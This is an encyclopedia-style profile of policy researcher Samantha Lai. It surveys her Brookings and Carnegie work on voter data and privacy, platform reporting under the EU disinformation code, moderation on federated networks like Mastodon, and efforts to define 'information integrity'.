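# Samantha Lai: research at Brookings and Carnegie on disinformation, platforms and generative AI

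## Education, posts and collaborators

Samantha Lai is a policy researcher who has written on disinformation, platform regulation and, more recently, generative AI. She worked at two think tanks in Washington, D.C., the Brookings Institution, in its Center for Technology Innovation, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which she has since left. Her work there began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and continued after it. She started with social media and brought many of the same questions to generative AI.

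A few terms recur throughout that work. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is the same material spread without that intent. If someone invents a wrong polling date to deceive voters, a voter who passes it on in good faith is spreading misinformation. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway what an audience believes or does, often through fake accounts or hidden sponsors. It can use accurate material, as long as the audience does not know who is behind it.

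"Information environment" is the broadest of these terms. It covers the people who make, share and interpret information, their technology, the content and the relations between them. Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project*, the home page of Lai's last team there, describes a space in which people make sense of the world "using tools from alphabets to artificial intelligence". That definition includes AI, so a researcher of the information environment who turns to chatbots and image generators is still working in the same field.

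### From Wellesley to Brookings

Lai holds a B.A. in political science from Wellesley College in Massachusetts. Her official Carnegie Endowment biography lists the Brookings center and the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, as earlier employers. Lawfare, a law and national security publication that has carried her work, describes her as a research analyst at both, though it covers the two jobs in a single phrase and may be simplifying. The biographies don't give dates for her degree or her time at the Institute. She most likely worked at the Institute before Brookings, since the biographies list it after Brookings and otherwise run backwards from her latest post.

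Brookings says its Center for Technology Innovation produces research to inform public debate and policymaking on technology in the United States and elsewhere. Some of the center's shorter work appears in TechTank, which is both an online magazine and a podcast. Brookings' *Exploring the intersection of tech policy and LGBTQ+ rights* names the podcast's regular moderators as Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the center, and Darrell West. Lai helped produce the podcast and sometimes hosted it. An older biography at the Federation of American Scientists lists her research subjects from those years as platform governance (the public and private rules for online services), content moderation (the services' decisions on what to remove, label or leave up), and the overlap between privacy and civil rights.

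The best date for the Brookings post comes from one of the guest-hosted episodes. Lai (2022), in a Pride Month episode of *TechTank*, spoke with David Johns of the National Black Justice Coalition and Chris Wood of LGBT Tech about how privacy, content moderation and facial recognition shape the online lives of LGBTQ+ people. The episode notice, dated 13 June 2022, lists her as a research assistant at the center. An undated biography on BRINK News, a business site, gives the same title. Lawfare and FAS both list her as a "research analyst" for the Brookings years, so she was probably promoted between June 2022 and her move to Carnegie.

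Two written pieces by Lai from that summer can be dated. In *Data misuse and disinformation*, Tepper (2022) listed Lai's commentary on the coming midterm elections in a daily digest on 21 June. Tepper listed a longer piece on privacy on 18 July, less than a month after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The Regulatory Review's *Mitigating Algorithmic Harms*, a round-up of scholarship on regulation, credits the privacy piece to Lai and Brooke Tanner, also of Brookings.

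That ruling made the subject of Lai and Tanner's joint Brookings piece, *Examining the intersection of data privacy and civil rights*, urgent. They argued that period-tracking apps, phone locations, text messages and search histories could all become evidence against people who seek abortions, and they pointed to trials in Mississippi and Indiana where searches or messages had already been used as evidence. They also described how data collected for one purpose could be used for another against other groups. A Catholic news outlet had used location data from the dating app Grindr to follow a priest, who later resigned. Of 50 prayer apps for Muslims, only five encrypted any personal data. During the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, the FBI obtained a warrant for the location data of Android phones that had passed near the headquarters of a Seattle police union.

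In this piece, Lai and Tanner treat AI as a way of sorting people. They cited a 2015 Carnegie Mellon University study that found Google's advertising algorithms showed higher-paying jobs to more men than women, and they objected to police facial recognition networks that include over 117 million American adults. They backed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that would have made companies collect less data and let people delete what companies held on them, but Congress never passed it. They also wanted lawmakers to address privacy and algorithmic bias together. Their argument doesn't involve generative AI, although the elections commentary a month earlier had mentioned deepfakes, which are fabricated videos made with machine learning.

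### Carnegie, and a team with two names

Lai was publishing for Carnegie by 21 November 2023, the date of *Operational Reporting in Practice* (Lai and Yadav, 2023), a study of corporate disclosure under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation. She therefore most likely moved from Brookings between July 2022 and November 2023. Carnegie promoted her from research analyst to senior research analyst, but the date of the promotion is not public either.

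The biographies of Lai still in circulation are a poor guide to when she held each post, because several describe past posts in the present tense. BRINK News lists her as a research assistant at Brookings, FAS as a research analyst at Carnegie, and Lawfare as a senior research analyst there. Tech Policy Press places her in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, which included her team. An article's date does not settle when she held the post listed with it, because Lawfare evidently updates its author notes without changing the articles. Its page for the June 2022 podcast introduces her as a research assistant at Brookings but ends with a note that lists her as a senior research analyst at Carnegie.

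FAS and Lawfare both associate Lai with the Partnership for Countering Influence Operations (PCIO). According to the *Carnegie Endowment* entry in DISARM Framework's third-party catalogue of organisations, the team's premise was that little progress would come without partnership between governments, the technology industry, the media, universities and civil society. Much of the work consisted of establishing what was already known. Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing the State of Knowledge* reports that the Partnership engaged more than 1,000 stakeholders and carried out surveys and meta-studies (studies of existing studies) on threats in the information environment.

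Carnegie's own biography of Lai lists a different team, the Information Environment Project. The project aims to help policymakers understand the information environment, think through the effects of trying to govern it, and identify measures that favour democracy. It is a response to democracies extending their control over what circulates within their borders with little evidence of what works. In Carnegie's view, they risk sliding towards authoritarianism or seeing their measures backfire as public trust falls. That concern is a reason to measure before proposing remedies, and Lai's 2025 paper on generative AI reflects the same preference.

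The two teams, both directed by Alicia Wanless, look like one group whose focus broadened from countering hostile campaigns to how a society's information should work. In her speaker's biography for an OECD forum on democracy, Wanless heads the Partnership, which aims at evidence-based policymaking "to counter threats within the information environment". A very similar text from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, names the new project instead, and there the evidence is meant to serve "the governance of the information environment". Her network supports "efforts" in Ukraine in one version and "information integrity efforts" there in the other.

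Carnegie has also moved older work under the new name. It lists a December 2021 commentary (Wanless 2021) under the Information Environment Project, but Lai, who was still at Brookings in June 2022, later joined a team that used the Partnership's name. Unless both names were in use at the same time, the new one was adopted after the commentary was published. The project label on any of Lai's own Carnegie papers is therefore weak evidence of the team's name when the paper was published.

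Carnegie says the project "builds on" the Partnership but does not call this a change of name. It mentions the Partnership under only one of the project's five lines of work, the one on the state of knowledge. The other four deal with national information ecosystems, information integrity, conflict, and the relations between governments, companies, researchers and citizens. It is therefore safer to call the project a successor, with the same director, at least one of the same analysts and a larger subject. Carnegie gives no date for the change.

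Both employers took money from companies whose conduct Lai wrote about. Brookings disclosed under the privacy piece that Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Google were general, unrestricted donors, and stated that the findings were the authors' own. Carnegie's Information Environment Project lists Google and Meta among its supporters, along with foundations such as Hewlett and Knight. Carnegie states that donors may not approve drafts or influence findings. Such funding is common in technology policy. The disclosures are not evidence that a donor shaped any particular conclusion, but they are relevant to judging proposals on what platforms should have to reveal.

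### Co-authors

Most of Lai's Carnegie papers have several authors and present their joint positions. Wanless, the senior figure among her co-authors, studied in the War Studies department at King's College London and wrote *The Information Animal*, a book on humans, technology and the competition over reality. She has been working with Princeton University to develop the Institute for Research on the Information Environment, a planned shared facility that Carnegie likens to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The comparison reflects the view that research on the information environment is too small and too scattered to keep up with the decisions that depend on it.

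Lai worked on operational reporting and information integrity with Kamya Yadav, who has also written on research methods in political science. Operational reporting is the regular disclosure by online services of how they run and enforce their own policies. Information integrity is a contested term for the condition that a healthy information environment should have. In *Other Publications*, Yadav lists another joint paper, a crisis response framework for information integrity, which they wrote with Iryna Adam and Arthur Nelson, now co-director of the Technology and International Affairs Program.

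The work on generative AI included authors from outside Carnegie. Ben Nimmo, who wrote in a personal capacity, investigates influence operations at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he sees how AI systems are misused. Derek Ruths is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal who specializes in measurement.

Lai also published alone. Her solo pieces are not about AI, though they appeared more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Lai (2024) appeared on 12 December 2024 in *Understanding the Information Environment*, which gathered researchers from around the world to criticise approaches that Europe and North America tend to treat as universal. In March 2025, Lai (2025) presented a compendium on the same theme, intended to help decision-makers see how existing efforts could apply more widely. Bouziane Zaid wrote about how culture shapes the way people in the United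 Arab Emirates get their information, and Rodrigo Gómez used Mexico to argue that researchers should study differences within countries.

### After Carnegie

Lai no longer works at Carnegie, according to her biography there, which gives no departure date or next employer. The compendium's page labels her a "Former Senior Research Analyst", but that label, like Lawfare's author notes, may be a later update, so it doesn't establish that she had left by March 2025.

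A copy of Lai's Bluesky profile lists her later post as product policy manager at Meta's Instagram and Threads. The profile is the only source for this and doesn't show when she started. Meta's advertisement for a post with the same title, *Product Policy Manager, Instagram and Threads*, describes someone who works closely with product and engineering teams, advises them on policy, and designs policies for new products, taking into account safety, integrity, privacy, transparency, expression and the company's business priorities. Meta also signed the European code on disinformation. Lai's earlier work judged the disclosures of such companies from outside, and if the profile is accurate, she has since helped write policies at one of them.

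## Platforms, voters' data and public reporting

At Brookings in 2022, Lai argued that governments should set rules for platforms. At Carnegie, she turned to what companies should disclose and, later, to networks that no single company runs. Rules for platforms depend on disclosure, because regulators can enforce little if they cannot see how a service ranks posts, sells advertising or removes accounts.

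### From personal data to the polling place

Lai's commentary on the 2022 midterm elections opens with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles. Campaigns used the data to target advertising without the users' consent. Lai added that this happened in foreign elections in over 200 countries, but that figure must be a mistake, because it exceeds the number of United Nations members.

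Lai described how platforms record what people browse and buy and where they go, building profiles that voters have little control over. Ranking algorithms use these profiles to pick posts that each user is likely to engage with. People then see more of what they already believe, and a false claim can take hold in a group with little contradiction. Lai thought this contributed to the tensions that fed both the Stop the Steal movement, which disputed the 2020 presidential result, and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

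Advertisers can use the same data to reach a narrow audience, a practice called microtargeting. Geofencing adds location data by drawing a boundary on a map and detecting the phones that cross it. In 2020 the group CatholicVote did this at a church to send pro-Trump messages to churchgoers, thereby collecting information about voters' religion without notice or consent.

The last step is voter suppression. Anyone who can single out Black or Latino voters can send them a wrong polling date, a warning that police or armed people will be at the polls, or a message that voting is pointless. Russian propagandists used social media in 2016 to discourage Black voters from supporting Hillary Clinton. Lai noted that bots and deepfakes add to the threat.

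Lai had a real case for almost every step, but no single case included all of them. CatholicVote was trying to persuade people, and Lai didn't estimate how many voters any campaign had kept at home. Some evidence from the 2022 midterms points to small effects. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalled six networks of fake accounts that Twitter had connected to China and Iran, and that DiResta and other researchers then analysed. The networks posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the midterms, and 592,333 of those got no likes. These were foreign accounts posting publicly, so the figures don't establish what a domestic campaign could do with paid, targeted advertising.

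The evidence of harm is firmer in commerce. Lai and Tanner, in their piece on privacy and civil rights, reported that Facebook's targeting options had let companies such as Uber show job openings only to young men, and that mortgage brokers had used cookies to offer African Americans and Latinos higher interest rates. This kind of harm doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind, since a woman who never sees the advertisement can't apply for the job. Lai and Tanner are part of a wider movement. Allen and Muhawe (2024), in *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?*, described a growing number of American scholars and advocates who connect privacy with civil rights, a body of law that Congress built to fight discrimination against groups.

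### Three remedies and the objection from free speech

Lai's first remedy was to extend voter protections to the internet. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 already forbid voter intimidation. The For the People Act, which failed in the Senate in 2021, would have made it a federal crime to use the internet to intimidate voters or spread disinformation about when and where to vote.

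She also wanted Congress to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, above all for its ban on collecting and using data to discriminate. The bill would also have given individuals a limited right to sue.

Her third proposal was outside supervision. Twitter had banned political advertising, Facebook had stopped it after the 2020 election and then resumed, and Spotify had just brought it back after two years. Each company set its own policy and could change it at will, while disinformation moved between them. Lai therefore backed a plan by Tom Wheeler, a Brookings colleague, for a federal digital agency that would define what platforms must do about misinformation and privacy abuses.

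She conceded that much of this was old. Politicians have always changed their message to suit the audience, and the exclusion of minority voters runs from the Jim Crow laws to present-day purges of the voter rolls. But she argued that the new tools cost little or nothing, so anyone at home or abroad can use them, and that they run on data voters cannot control. This argument best supports the privacy law, which would address what is new. The case for punishing people who lie about polling dates doesn't depend on the tools being new, because the same lie does as much damage in print.

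The harder objection concerns free speech. The First Amendment allows politicians to lie about their opponents, as Lai acknowledged, and leaves voters to judge. A ban on false polling dates can withstand this objection fairly well, because the date is a matter of record and nobody needs to misstate it to argue about politics. The objection is stronger against a digital agency, because its officials would have to decide what counts as misinformation, and Lai noted that the two parties could not agree on a definition. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, a study of European platform regulation, list the risk that governments could use statutory rules to justify censorship. The objection is weakest against a privacy law, which governs what companies do with data, not the content of posts.

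Congress has nonetheless returned repeatedly to the privacy law as a remedy without passing it. By April 2024 lawmakers had a successor bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. Brody (2024), testifying to a House committee for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, welcomed it as significant progress. A later draft dropped the protections against discrimination, which Lai had called the most important provision, and the Lawyers' Committee urged representatives to vote no. In April 2025 the Center for American Progress (2025) again sent a House committee its views on a federal privacy law, citing both bills as proof that the parties could work together. State laws fill little of the gap. A survey that Torres reported in *Data Privacy and AI Safeguards Are Essential to Protect Civil Rights* found meaningful civil rights protections in only two states' privacy laws.

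Lai had also pointed to existing bodies that worked on foreign disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which the US government has since dismantled. In 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, released documents from the center and accused it of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election through the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that DiResta helped to run. DiResta says that the center sent the group 15 relevant tips, that the group thought nine worth raising with a platform, and that no tip included a request to censor anything. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, but others can check the count because a congressman had published the files three years earlier. If a body that passed on tips can be accused of censorship, an agency with power to set standards for misinformation would certainly be accused of it too.

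### Company reports under the European code

Disclosure asks less of government, since officials need not rule on any particular post. Lai, Shiffman and Wanless (2023), in *Operational Reporting By Online Services*, worked out what companies could regularly report. They reviewed 98 proposals and 11 regulations or government policies, consulted a group of experts for a year, and arrived at eight categories:

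- types of users
- how the platform works, including its recommendation algorithms
- how the company makes and enforces policy
- its internal research
- outside requests to act on content or accounts
- requests for user data
- terms of service and privacy policies
- third parties with regular access to user data

The information would be useful in combination. For example, researchers can interpret the number of people a disinformation campaign reached only if they also know the size and make-up of the audience. The authors accepted that some details should go only to a restricted group of readers, because others could misuse them. They also wanted an independent body to audit the reports, since companies otherwise choose the method, scope and content themselves.

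The 2022 version of the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation was a test of the idea, because companies that signed it agreed to report regularly on what they did against disinformation. Lai and Yadav built a database from the first two rounds of reports, covering eight companies in the first (Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitch, Twitter and Vimeo) and four in the second.

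Most of what the Code asked companies to report was either actions, such as the number of accounts a company removed, or impressions, such as the number of people who saw a fact-check label. Lai and Yadav objected that neither shows whether anything changed. A platform can delete a false story without changing what its users believe, and a user can see a label and ignore it. They found measures of impact in six of the eight first-round reports, but such measures made up only 13 percent of all those they coded. The proportion was similar in the second round.

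The better examples gave specific figures. TikTok reported how often users cancelled a share after a label warned them that the content was unverified. Meta reported the proportion of users who did not click through to a post after seeing a fact-check label on it. Google and Microsoft estimated the advertising revenue that offending sites had lost. Even these figures need a comparison, because some users would have cancelled the share or passed over the post without any label.

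Lai and Yadav's most useful proposal was that platforms publish aggregate results of A/B tests when they change an algorithm to reduce the spread of disinformation. Technology companies routinely run these tests, in which they show two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compare the results. Lai and Yadav also suggested that platforms report how long a post stayed up before removal and how many banned users came back. They said companies that fund media literacy campaigns should report both what the campaigns cost and whether they changed behaviour.

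Some gaps in the reports had practical causes. Adobe and Twitch gave little information, partly because many questions concerned data they did not or could not collect. European privacy law limits what companies may record about individuals, so privacy and disclosure, both of which Lai supports, can conflict. The companies also published their reports as PDFs, from which researchers struggle to extract data. Lai and Yadav saw progress in the second round, when Google broke down its count of removed videos by range of views instead of giving a single total.

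Mündges and Park also studied the first-round reports, but they asked whether the largest platforms had supplied the information the Code called for, while Lai and Yadav asked whether the Code called for the right information. With a team of academics, Mündges and Park reviewed 859 pages from five companies and graded the response to each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3).

| Company | Average grade | Measures with missing figures | Measures with missing descriptions |
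|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The overall average was 1.9, or 2.0 for the four platforms other than Twitter, which left the Code in May 2023. Mündges and Park found that some answers didn't address what was asked. For example, Meta had listed an Instagram campaign on privacy settings and screen time under media literacy. They also found little evidence for Meta's statement about its fact-checking labels, "we know this program is working". Lai and Yadav had judged Meta's reporting on labels more favorably, crediting it with one of the few impact figures. The two studies suggest that full compliance would have improved the reports considerably but left the effect of most interventions unknown.

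In February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the Code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, with effect from 1 July 2025. Signing remains voluntary, and Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* singled out X, formerly Twitter, as a major platform that had not signed. For very large platforms that sign, full adherence may count as a measure to reduce the risks the Act requires them to address, and independent auditors check their compliance each year.

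Jahangir (2025), in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, called the move a "strategic pivot". It changed enforcement more than content. According to the website of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, the text is the 2022 version with technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble. An auditor can now establish whether a company kept its commitments, which addresses much of Mündges and Park's complaint. Lai and Yadav's complaint was about the content of the commitments, which has hardly changed.

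Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes the reporting round covering July to December 2025 as the first full cycle under the new status. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, announced in October that QuotaClimat, a French group concerned with climate information, had signed the code at the Commission's invitation.

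Lai's elections commentary carries a funding note like the one under the privacy piece, naming Meta as the donor to Brookings. According to Carnegie Endowment's *About the Project*, the PCIO, like its successor, received money from Google, Meta (listed as Facebook), Hewlett and Knight. Its other supporters were Microsoft, Twitter, WhatsApp, the Canadian government and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. Carnegie's limits on donors' influence also covered the choice of project participants. Mündges and Park disclosed research funding from the European Union, which initiated the Code.

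### Networks without an owner

A code of this kind needs companies that can sign it and file reports, and federated social media may have no such company. Mastodon, for example, looks much like Twitter to its users, but it consists of thousands of separate servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol. Volunteers run most of them, and each server sets its own rules.

Yoel Roth, who had led trust and safety at Twitter, and Lai examined how well federated platforms can defend themselves in *Securing Federated Platforms* (*Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, 2024). They compared the documented moderation tools of 12 centralised and federated services and held group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers. Mastodon's moderators could not block harmful links across the service or automatically match images against known child abuse material, and they worked by hand,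 post by post.

A company like Meta can search all its accounts for suspicious patterns, but a Mastodon administrator sees full logs for only one server, a deeper problem that more volunteers would not solve. An influence operation that places a few accounts on each of several large servers may look unremarkable on every one. Roth and Lai proposed shared responses to the worst harms, transparent governance, open-source tools and pooled data. They admitted a difficulty with openness, because an offender can learn how to avoid detection from the same evidence that lets one moderator check another's decision.

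Lai and Roth's example of the threat is weaker than their account of the defences. *Online Safety and the "Great Decentralization"* (Lai and Roth, 2024) described pravda.me, a Mastodon server in Saint Petersburg with over 17,000 active users in 2023. Its accounts mostly posted automated links to Russian news and amplified one another, and most had fewer than ten followers. Lai and Roth called the server a warning sign but acknowledged that it had found almost no audience. It is evidence that someone tried to reach one, and the network would have struggled to stop a more skilful attempt.

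These servers' main tool for acting on a large scale is defederation, in which one server cuts all contact with another, so that users on either side cannot see or answer the other's posts. After Gab, a network known for tolerating racist content, joined Mastodon in July 2019, most existing servers cut it off, and Gab withdrew months later. Threads, the Meta service that appears in Lai's later job title, had not yet connected when more than 800 servers promised to cut it off too.

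Lai, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *New Paradigms in Trust and Safety*, drew on a Carnegie workshop with 18 experts to ask when defederation, in which one server cuts off another, is justified. They compared the choice to blowing up a bridge between two cities. The decision looks easy if everyone across the river is hostile, but half the residents may be peaceful, and their government may lack the means to control the rest. Defederation protects users more efficiently than decisions on single posts, but it also cuts off people who did nothing wrong and may not know what others on their server did.

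The workshop participants agreed that defederation, or cutting the link to another server, suits servers clearly set up for spam. For harder cases, the authors considered the servers' sizes. If a server with 20 million users receives harmful posts from one with 5,000, whose moderators may be overstretched, the larger server could spend more on moderation and keep the link open. Defederating might leave the small server's users cut off from most of the people they talk to. A volunteer server has less choice, because defederation may be the only way to keep its workload manageable. This division of the burden seems fair, though it relies on large companies accepting costs to keep the network open.

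Mistaken blocks are also hard to undo. A server attacked by spammers can end up on the same blocklist as the server that sent the spam, and most servers other than Threads have no appeals process. Moderators share warnings under the hashtag #fediblock, which some people use to pursue personal quarrels. Lai and colleagues wanted large services to share their moderation tools and publish their blocklists, with reasons, in a machine-readable form. Threads already publishes a list, but its reasons are broad categories such as a breach of community guidelines, so an administrator who agrees with only some of Meta's rules can't tell which blocks to copy. Meta supported the work, and Carnegie stated that it alone was responsible for the content.

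## Defining information integrity

In *What Does Information Integrity Mean for Democracies?*, Yadav and Lai (2024) argued that reactive policies, such as removing or labelling false posts and cutting off hostile servers, can only go so far. They treated disinformation, misinformation and propaganda as symptoms of a larger problem, an insecure information environment that democracies have no coherent goal for improving. A government that only responds to each new threat never has to decide what a healthy information environment would be like, so it cannot tell whether its measures are helping to create one.

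The article appeared in Lawfare on 22 March 2024, four days after Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, gave a speech on the same theme. By then, governments and the United Nations had settled on "information integrity" as the name of the goal. The Carnegie Endowment's *Fostering Information Integrity* makes the political case that democracies need a vision of their own because authoritarian governments already have one, which is central control. It adds that the term can guide policy only if its components are properly identified and defined. Lai and her co-authors worked on that definition between 2023 and 2026 and changed it during that time.

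### A term from computer security

Information security specialists have used the term "information integrity" since the 1970s for the quality of information in a closed system, such as a company's database. They usually name three components. Accuracy means that a record stays within an accepted deviation from a set standard. Consistency means that repeated instances of the same information match across places and over time. Reliability depends on whether the information is complete, recent and traceable to its origin. If two branches of a bank hold different addresses for one customer, an employee can find the right one and correct the records.

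Nobody has that authority over a whole society. Yadav and Lai pointed out that who makes a correction, and how, also matters in public debate. They also did not think that everyone should receive identical information, which is roughly what consistency means in a database. No one could check whether every citizen's knowledge is complete, so they proposed to judge reliability by looking at the media and other institutions that produce information for the public.

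### A framework from the war in Ukraine

Their definitions came from a crisis project. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the PCIO ran a network, supported by Canada's foreign ministry, of 54 government agencies, technology companies and civil society organisations that were trying to protect Ukraine's information environment. *Emergency Management and Information Integrity* (Adam, Lai and colleagues, 9 November 2023) drew on eleven months of the network's records and 57 assessments of what participants needed. It also collected the measures made public by four large technology companies and by members and observers of the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, which deals with foreign threats to democracy.

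Participants often said they had no clear idea of success beyond ending the war and helping Ukrainians. They duplicated one another's work and did not know whom to ask for help. The authors offered information integrity as a shared definition of success, with six components.

| Component | Meaning in the information environment | Example from Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | People have steady access to information, including the ability to stay online | Companies and governments donated equipment such as Starlink |
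| Reliability | People have suitable sources, including sustainable and independent media | Donors gave media development organisations money and expertise |
| Accuracy | Information is correct or precise | Fact-checkers worked in Ukraine and across Europe |
| Fidelity | Audiences understand information as its producer intended | Trainers taught media literacy and warned people about false claims in advance |
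| Safety | People are protected from danger or injury | Companies and governments supplied cybersecurity software to Ukrainian officials |
| Transparency | Those who respond to the crisis work openly and account for their dealings with one another | Government agencies told companies and civil society what they were doing |

Adam and colleagues based the timing of measures on emergency management, the planning that governments already use for natural disasters. Its four stages are prevention and mitigation, which reduce the risk before a crisis; preparedness, which builds the capacity to act; response, which covers the crisis; and recovery, which deals with the damage.

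Consistency includes keeping people online during an attack. In the prevention stage, a government invests in cybersecurity so that fewer attacks succeed. To prepare, it agrees with companies on how they would supply back-up connections, then rehearses the plan in a simulated crisis. During an attack, it pays for temporary communications infrastructure. Afterwards, it rebuilds the permanent network, works with the platforms to review any emergency content rules, and assesses how steady people's access has become.

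The first two stages provide most of the benefit, because a government that starts negotiating after the network fails has already lost time. Adam and colleagues reported that unclear government requests had led to mismatched expectations and even harmful efforts by companies. They cited US senators' questions to the Pentagon about Starlink in Ukraine.

They found that governments and companies had focused on response. Companies had disclosed few preparations, though they may have made others privately. There was little data on recovery because the project closed before that stage. Funding was a particular problem. Ukrainian media development organisations used existing grants to buy protective equipment for journalists, but then lacked the capacity to apply for new ones, just as the collapsing economy cut off their other income. The authors proposed that donors negotiate contracts in advance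 so that they could release money at short notice.

The framework remains untested. The authors wrote that they could say "conclusively" that a plan would have sped up one of their efforts, building a legal case against Russian war propaganda. They had no similar effort that did have a plan to compare it with, so the claim is an informed judgement by people who did the coordinating. They also acknowledged that Ukraine was unusually well prepared, because its government had stepped up its work on the information environment after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

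In Lawfare, Yadav and Lai applied the six components beyond emergencies. They added fidelity to the original three because people can receive the same information and interpret it differently. They added safety because speaking or reporting in public can put people in danger, which is rarely true of handling a company's records. They added transparency because citizens expect more accountability from a democratic government than from a private company. They also widened consistency to cover the degree of censorship, so a state that blocks websites would score worse by its own standard. None of the components is specific to AI, although the article opens with AI in election campaigns.

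Yadav and Lai expected the definition to help governments develop measurements, but they did not supply any. They thought fidelity would probably be the hardest to measure. Their definition of accuracy includes fact-checking, which is a way of pursuing accuracy, but a country could have many fact-checkers because so much of what circulates there is false.

### Testing the definition

Two years later, Yadav and Lai, writing with Wanless, were more critical of the term. *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity* (Yadav, Wanless and Lai, 2026) examined eight multilateral initiatives launched since 2018, six of which defined it. In 2023 the United Nations used exactly the three attributes from computer security, but its Global Principles of 2024 instead describe an ecosystem where people fully enjoy freedom of expression and where accurate, reliable information, free from discrimination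 and hate, is available to all. The authors preferred the earlier definition because the later one mixes qualities of information with the results that good information should bring. A Council of Europe committee on the integrity of online information defined disinformation, misinformation and 13 related terms, but not information integrity.

The paper also reviewed 48 documents from 2000 to early 2024, of which 30 defined the term. Of those definitions, 23 (77 percent) drew at least partly on accuracy, consistency and reliability, and 13 of the 23 added further criteria. The documents contained 36 different criteria, 20 of which appeared only once. Only six documents explained what their attributes meant.

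The 77 percent figure probably overstates how far people agree on what the term means for a whole society. The authors found the documents through Google Search, and 44 percent of them concerned closed systems such as health records or company networks, for which specialists had devised the original definition. The many rarely used criteria are better evidence for the authors' main point, that people use the same words for different things. The authors could imagine one initiative demanding stricter regulation of media accuracy while another defended the media's freedom from political restrictions, both in the name of information integrity, though they had not yet seen such a conflict.

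To judge the term, they used eight criteria from political science, which Gerring proposed in *What Makes a Concept Good?* (1999): familiarity, resonance, parsimony, coherence, differentiation, depth, usefulness in building theories, and usefulness within a field of related concepts. A concept rarely does well on all eight, so whoever defines it has to trade some against others.

Parsimony means that a definition should be short. Gerring thought it should be possible to explain a concept "without listing a half-dozen attributes". Coherence requires the attributes to belong together. Gerring's counterexample is the "curly head-of-state", a category that combines two unrelated facts about a person. Differentiation separates a concept from similar ones. Depth is how much the things a concept covers have in common. It conflicts with parsimony because a deeper concept tends to need a longer description.

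Yadav and colleagues' own 2023 definition does badly on parsimony. They counted it as one of the two longest in their review, with seven attributes. The 2023 paper lists six, which is still the half-dozen that Gerring warned against. The review also placed the definition among those that stretch the term from information to the whole system around it, a move they now considered a threat to coherence. For example, accuracy is a quality of a statement, while transparency in the 2023 list is a quality of how governments and others behave.

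They called the attempt "imperfect", but it was the only one in their review that defined its attributes for the information environment. That is an advantage in depth over most of the other definitions, which they criticised as bare lists.

They had a broader concern about how "information integrity" differed from "disinformation". Many policymakers had adopted the new term because the old one had become politically charged. Yet one international group's map of information integrity organisations listed fact-checkers, media literacy trainers and similar bodies that had only their work against misinformation and disinformation in common. If the new term means the same as the old one, it will attract the same opposition.

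Yadav and colleagues concluded that the concept is not yet good but could become so. Gerring, however, held that concepts should be judged against the available alternatives, and Yadav and colleagues did not offer a replacement definition. It is therefore unclear whether a shorter definition would work better in an open society, where they considered the original three attributes inadequate.

They recommended that governments and others start by agreeing on why they want information integrity. Governments and others should then map how people in a country produce, consume, share and govern information, and look for weak points. They should choose a concise set of attributes only after that, then define each one and decide how to measure it. The public should have a say, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, because even the best definitions and policies will be pointless if people do not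 trust them.

In the conclusion, the authors also separate the integrity of information from the integrity of the information environment, and both from the outcomes that people hope for. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, where they wrote that information integrity must itself cover production, consumption, dissemination and governance. If the conclusion is their final position, staying online, safety and transparency no longer belong in the definition. That would be a sensible retreat from the Lawfare article, because an internet blackout stops people from reading an accurate report without making the report any less accurate, and a blackout needs a different remedy from an error.

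### Empty term or licence to censor

Yadav and Lai had themselves warned that the term might end up as "yet another empty buzzword". ARTICLE 19 (2024), an international organisation that defends freedom of expression, raised a similar concern about the UN's proposed code of conduct on information integrity, saying that key concepts first needed to be clarified and discussed. Yadav and Lai responded, in both 2024 and 2026, by defining the term more carefully.

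A careful definition would not satisfy every critic. Santos (2024), in *Why Do We Need to Discuss So-called "Information Integrity"?*, imagined a government that bans a demonstration as a danger to democratic stability, while the organisers say that it wants to silence criticism. Checking the information cannot settle this dispute, which is about politics and who may decide. Santos also described a citizen who receives complete information about a vaccine but rejects that information because it does not fit their worldview. Fidelity, the component closest to this problem, covers whether people understand a message but not whether they accept it.

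Santos also objected that the literature came almost entirely from the United States and Europe, a bias Yadav and Lai acknowledged too. Santos still wanted to keep the term and contest its meaning. In *Integridade da informação*, Santos (2024) saw the term's newness as a chance to build an agenda around the struggles of societies like Brazil's, including those against inequality, racism and environmental destruction. Yadav and colleagues cited the earlier article when they questioned the assumption that governments should take a leading role everywhere.

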